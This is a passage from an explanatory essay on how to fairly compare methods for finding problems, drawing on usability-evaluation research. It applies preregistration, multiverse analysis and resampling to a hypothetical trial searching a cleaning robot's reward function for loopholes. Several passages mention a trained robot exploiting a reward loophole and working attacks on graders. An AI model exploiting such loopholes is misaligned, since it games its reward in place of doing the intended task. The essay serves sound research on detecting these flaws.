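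The main disagreement between the two experiments seems to come from the people and techniques they compared. Jeffries and colleagues' winning technique was inspection by specialists. The other experiment's walkthroughs, done by a mix of users, developers and specialists, were more like the two techniques Jeffries and colleagues gave engineers. Those two techniques found slightly more problems than the user test but fewer severe ones (12 and 9, compared with 18). So both experiments suggest that testing finds more severe problems than guided inspection by people who are mostly not specialists.

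The two studies still disagree about cost. Jeffries and colleagues found testing more expensive than any kind of inspection, but Karat and colleagues did not. The teams may have counted different parts of the work, though the small samples and different software could also explain the disagreement.

### Replies and a different kind of test

Researchers largely took the critique seriously. The journal published it in a special issue with about 60 pages of commentary and a rejoinder, according to the bibliography dblp. Mackay's *Triangulation within and across HCI disciplines* praised the critique and argued that no single study can rule out every source of error. Mackay wanted researchers to repeat each other's experiments and study the same question with several kinds of evidence. In one of Mackay's experiments, people learned text-editing commands equally well whether tips appeared at relevant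 or random moments, but nearly all disliked the random tips. Someone who measured only learning would have recommended the cheaper random system.

Later critics doubted that better experiments would be enough. Woolrych and colleagues argue that a trial compares particular ways of setting up two methods, with particular people and tasks, not the methods in general. On this view, even a trial with perfect counting rules can show only that one checklist, used in one way, beat one kind of free search, not that checklists beat free search in general. That result is still useful to an organisation planning to use the same checklist in a similar way.

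Gray and Salzman also describe an experiment by Bailey, Allan and Raiello whose final measure was not a count of problems. Inspection had identified 29 problems in a design. The researchers fixed all 29 in one version and only two problems seen in user tests in another. Users worked faster with the two-fix version than with the original, but the version with 29 fixes was no faster than the one with two. A second experiment, with a graphical interface and 43 problems from inspection, gave the same pattern. Gray and Salzman suspect that many of the reported problems were false alarms, but warn that total task time is a crude measure and could miss real problems.

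Organisers could do something similar with the cleaning robot. They could repair the reward function once for each method's list, train a robot on each version and compare how well the homes end up cleaned. This would avoid arguments about splitting and merging. But with only a few training runs, there might be no robot that exploits R2, so free search might get no credit for finding the only severe loophole. The result would also depend on the quality of the repairs.

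### Registering the rules in advance

Preregistration means publishing the scoring rules and the planned analysis before the search starts. It prevents organisers from choosing the most flattering score afterwards. If two methods are equally good and organisers have four independent scores to choose from, there is about a 94% chance that at least one score will favour the method they prefer. Real scores overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but the cleaning-robot trial shows how easy it is to find a favourable score.

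One paper that Gray and Salzman reviewed claimed that problems with clearly marked exits were harder to find than other problems. They calculated that this was one apparent difference among 306 possible comparisons of that type, with no statistical test to show that it was more than chance.

For the cleaning robot, organisers need to register more than "the number of root causes". Besides the rules for fixes and doubtful matches, they need to state who decides what the designer wants and whether set-up time counts. They should also name one main score, say how large a lead they would regard as meaningful, and state any limit on the number of reports. In the comparison of 17 professional evaluations that Lauesen and Musgrove analysed, teams could report at most 50 problems, and seven teams reported 49 or 50. The limit probably kept those teams from reporting some findings and had no effect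 on the other teams.

Registering a rule doesn't make it fair. The inventor of a structured method can register a rule that counts root causes and ignores set-up time, knowing from a pilot study that this favours the method. Having supporters of both methods agree on the rules is a good safeguard. Hartson and colleagues argued that usability methods could not be reliably compared without standard criteria. Shared criteria would also make it harder for researchers to invent their own for each new trial.

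A registered rule can also turn out to be bad. Suppose the plan counts only loopholes that the designer confirms, and the designer later admits misunderstanding R6. Even if the corrected result is better, the organisers should publish it alongside the result under the registered rule and give the reason for the change.

### Scoring every defensible combination

A multiverse analysis repeats the calculation for every combination of choices that a reasonable person could defend. For the cleaning robot, suppose that organisers count root causes and consider these options:

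- all seven root causes, or only the four that the designer confirmed
- severity weights of 1, 1 and 1, of 1, 2 and 3, or of 1, 3 and 9
- with or without multiplying by the chance of use
- totals, rates per hour with set-up, or rates per hour without it

There are 2 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 36 combinations. Free search wins 26 and the structured method wins 10. The table shows how many of the six combinations in each cell favour the structured method.

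| Root causes counted | Totals | Per hour, with set-up | Per hour, without set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Confirmed four | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

Free search wins under every combination of rules that uses hourly rates and includes set-up. People who disagree about severity or the designer's verdict can therefore still agree on the winner by that measure. They only need to settle how to count effort, which is easier than settling all the rules at once.

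Testing combinations of rules also reveals effects that changing one rule at a time would miss. If scorers count only confirmed root causes, the structured method's 5–3 lead becomes a 3–2 lead for free search. If they also weight each root cause by its chance of use, the structured method leads again, 1.8 to 1.6, because its two confirmed root causes each have a 90% chance of use, while free search's three have chances of 90%, 50% and 20%.

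Free search's 26 wins are 72% of the combinations, but that proportion depends on which options the organisers include, so it isn't the probability that free search is the better method. One objection is to the totals, because the structured method had two and a half times as many hours. Without the totals, the structured method wins only 3 of 24 combinations. Another is to the hourly rates, because discovery curves usually flatten and the methods ran for different times. Without the hourly rates, the structured method wins 7 of 12. Both objections are sound, so the best response is to run the trial again with equal hours.

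Organisers should therefore register the list of options as well as the main score. They should leave out combinations that nobody would use, since adding ten variations of a poor rule can make a weak result look robust. They should also keep results for different purposes separate. An average of the results with and without set-up time wouldn't help a team that has to write a checklist or a team that already has one.

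Usability researchers tried a related approach soon after the first experiments. In *Comparing studies that compare usability assessment methods*, Muller, Dayton and Root (1993) re-examined four comparisons, including those by Jeffries and colleagues and by Karat and colleagues. They used measures such as problem classes found per hour, cost per problem and the likelihood of finding severe problems. No technique was consistently better, and the paper is subtitled "an unsuccessful search for stable criteria". Changing the measures can't make studies comparable if they differ in people, software and procedure.

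### Resampling people and reward functions

A multiverse analysis shows how much a result depends on the rules, but not how much it depends on chance. To measure the effect of chance, organisers need to know how many independent pieces of evidence they have. Jeffries and colleagues had 206 problems but only seven independent lists, four from specialists and one from each of the other techniques. Treating the 206 problems as independent would make the result look far more certain than it was, as counting attempts instead of tasks did in the tests of repaired Terminal Bench graders.

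A standard formula shows the size of the error. If each searcher produces *k* findings, and findings from the same searcher have a correlation of *ρ* on the outcome being measured, then *N* findings carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

*N* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

Suppose four searchers each produce ten findings, and the validity of findings from the same searcher has a correlation of 0.3. The 40 findings then provide about as much evidence as 11 independent ones. Splitting each finding into three exploits would raise the count to 120 but add almost no new evidence.

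If organisers assigned people to methods at random, they can test whether the lead could be due to chance by shuffling the method labels. They keep each person's whole list together, reassign the labels in every possible way and count how often the lead is at least as large as the real one. With three people per method, there are only 20 possible assignments. Even if all three checklist users beat all three free searchers, a result that extreme, or its reverse, would arise by chance 10% of the time. With five people per method, there are 252 assignments, and the figure falls below 1%.

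Lauesen and Musgrove took the number of teams into account in their comparison. Musgrove had reduced about 600 reports to 145 distinct problems. Inspection teams alone reported 34 of these, and testing teams alone reported 39. These 73 problems are weaker evidence than they seem that the techniques find different things, because 54 of them were each reported by only one team and so had to count as unique to that team's technique.

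Lauesen and Musgrove calculated what chance would produce if teams using either technique were equally likely to find a given problem. With nine testing teams and eight inspection teams, a problem that five teams found would have a 16.3% chance of coming from exactly four testing teams and one inspection team. One problem had this pattern, which might otherwise have looked like a strength of testing. They applied this analysis to all the problems and concluded from it that the techniques did not differ significantly.

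The comparison should account for variation between reward functions as well as between people. A hundred people searching the cleaning robot's reward function could show clearly which method works better on that function, but not which would work better on a driving reward. If the trial covers several reward functions, organisers can repeatedly draw random samples of both people and reward functions, with replacement, and recalculate the difference between the methods each time. Each draw should use the same reward functions for both methods and keep each person's findings together. The middle 95% of the results gives a rough range for the difference.

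This procedure, called bootstrapping, works well for averages per person but not for pooled totals. Ten random draws with replacement from a group of ten people include only about 6.5 different people on average. Repeated people add no new loopholes, so the totals come out too low. Organisers should use rarefaction for pooled totals instead.

Resampling can't make up for a very small trial. A trial with three reward functions can produce only 10 different samples, so the resulting range would be unreliable. Resampling also doesn't correct errors in the scorers' verdicts. If the scorers wrongly merged two loopholes, every sample will contain the same mistake, unless the organisers also repeat the analysis with another scorer's verdicts.

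### Publishing the item-level table

Readers can recalculate the result only if the organisers publish the individual findings as well as the totals. Molich and Jeffries, who organised the comparison of 17 evaluations, reached no conclusion about which technique was better, but they made the teams' reports available, which allowed Lauesen and Musgrove to do their analysis. In an earlier experiment, Jeffries and colleagues merged problems only within each technique, so readers can't tell from the published totals how many problems two techniques had in common.

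A table for a loophole trial should have one row per report, including reports that the scorers rejected. These columns would let readers change most of the rules:

| Columns | What readers can recalculate |
|---|---|
| Method, anonymous searcher code and reward function | Averages per person, pooled totals and resampling |
| Exploit, root cause and affected tasks, with any alternative groupings | The unit of counting and the effect of doubtful merges |
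| Each scorer's verdict, the designer's verdict and their reasons | Results under stricter or looser validity rules |
| Each rater's severity band | Results with different weights |
| Evidence of use, with the model tested and number of runs | Results with different estimates of exploitability |
| Time of the report, with set-up and search hours listed separately | Discovery curves and rates per hour |
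| What prompted the searcher to find it | Credit for findings that the method did not prompt |

The organisers should also publish the code that computes the main score from this table. Readers could then use the false-split formula to estimate how many merging errors would change the winner.

If some details are unsafe to publish, such as a working attack on a grader that developers still use, the organisers can publish codes and general descriptions and give the full reports to an independent reviewer. Readers could still change the weights, the validity rule and the treatment of effort, but they would have to rely on the reviewer to check the merging.

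Even a complete table contains only what searchers decided to report. Reeves (2018), in *How UX Practitioners Produce Findings in Usability Testing*, studied professionals at a design consultancy as they watched user tests. They decided together what counted as a problem, and often dropped possible problems during the discussion. People searching for loopholes probably do this too, and a checklist could change what they drop as well as what they notice. Organisers could ask a few searchers using each method to think aloud, then compare the recordings with the submitted reports.
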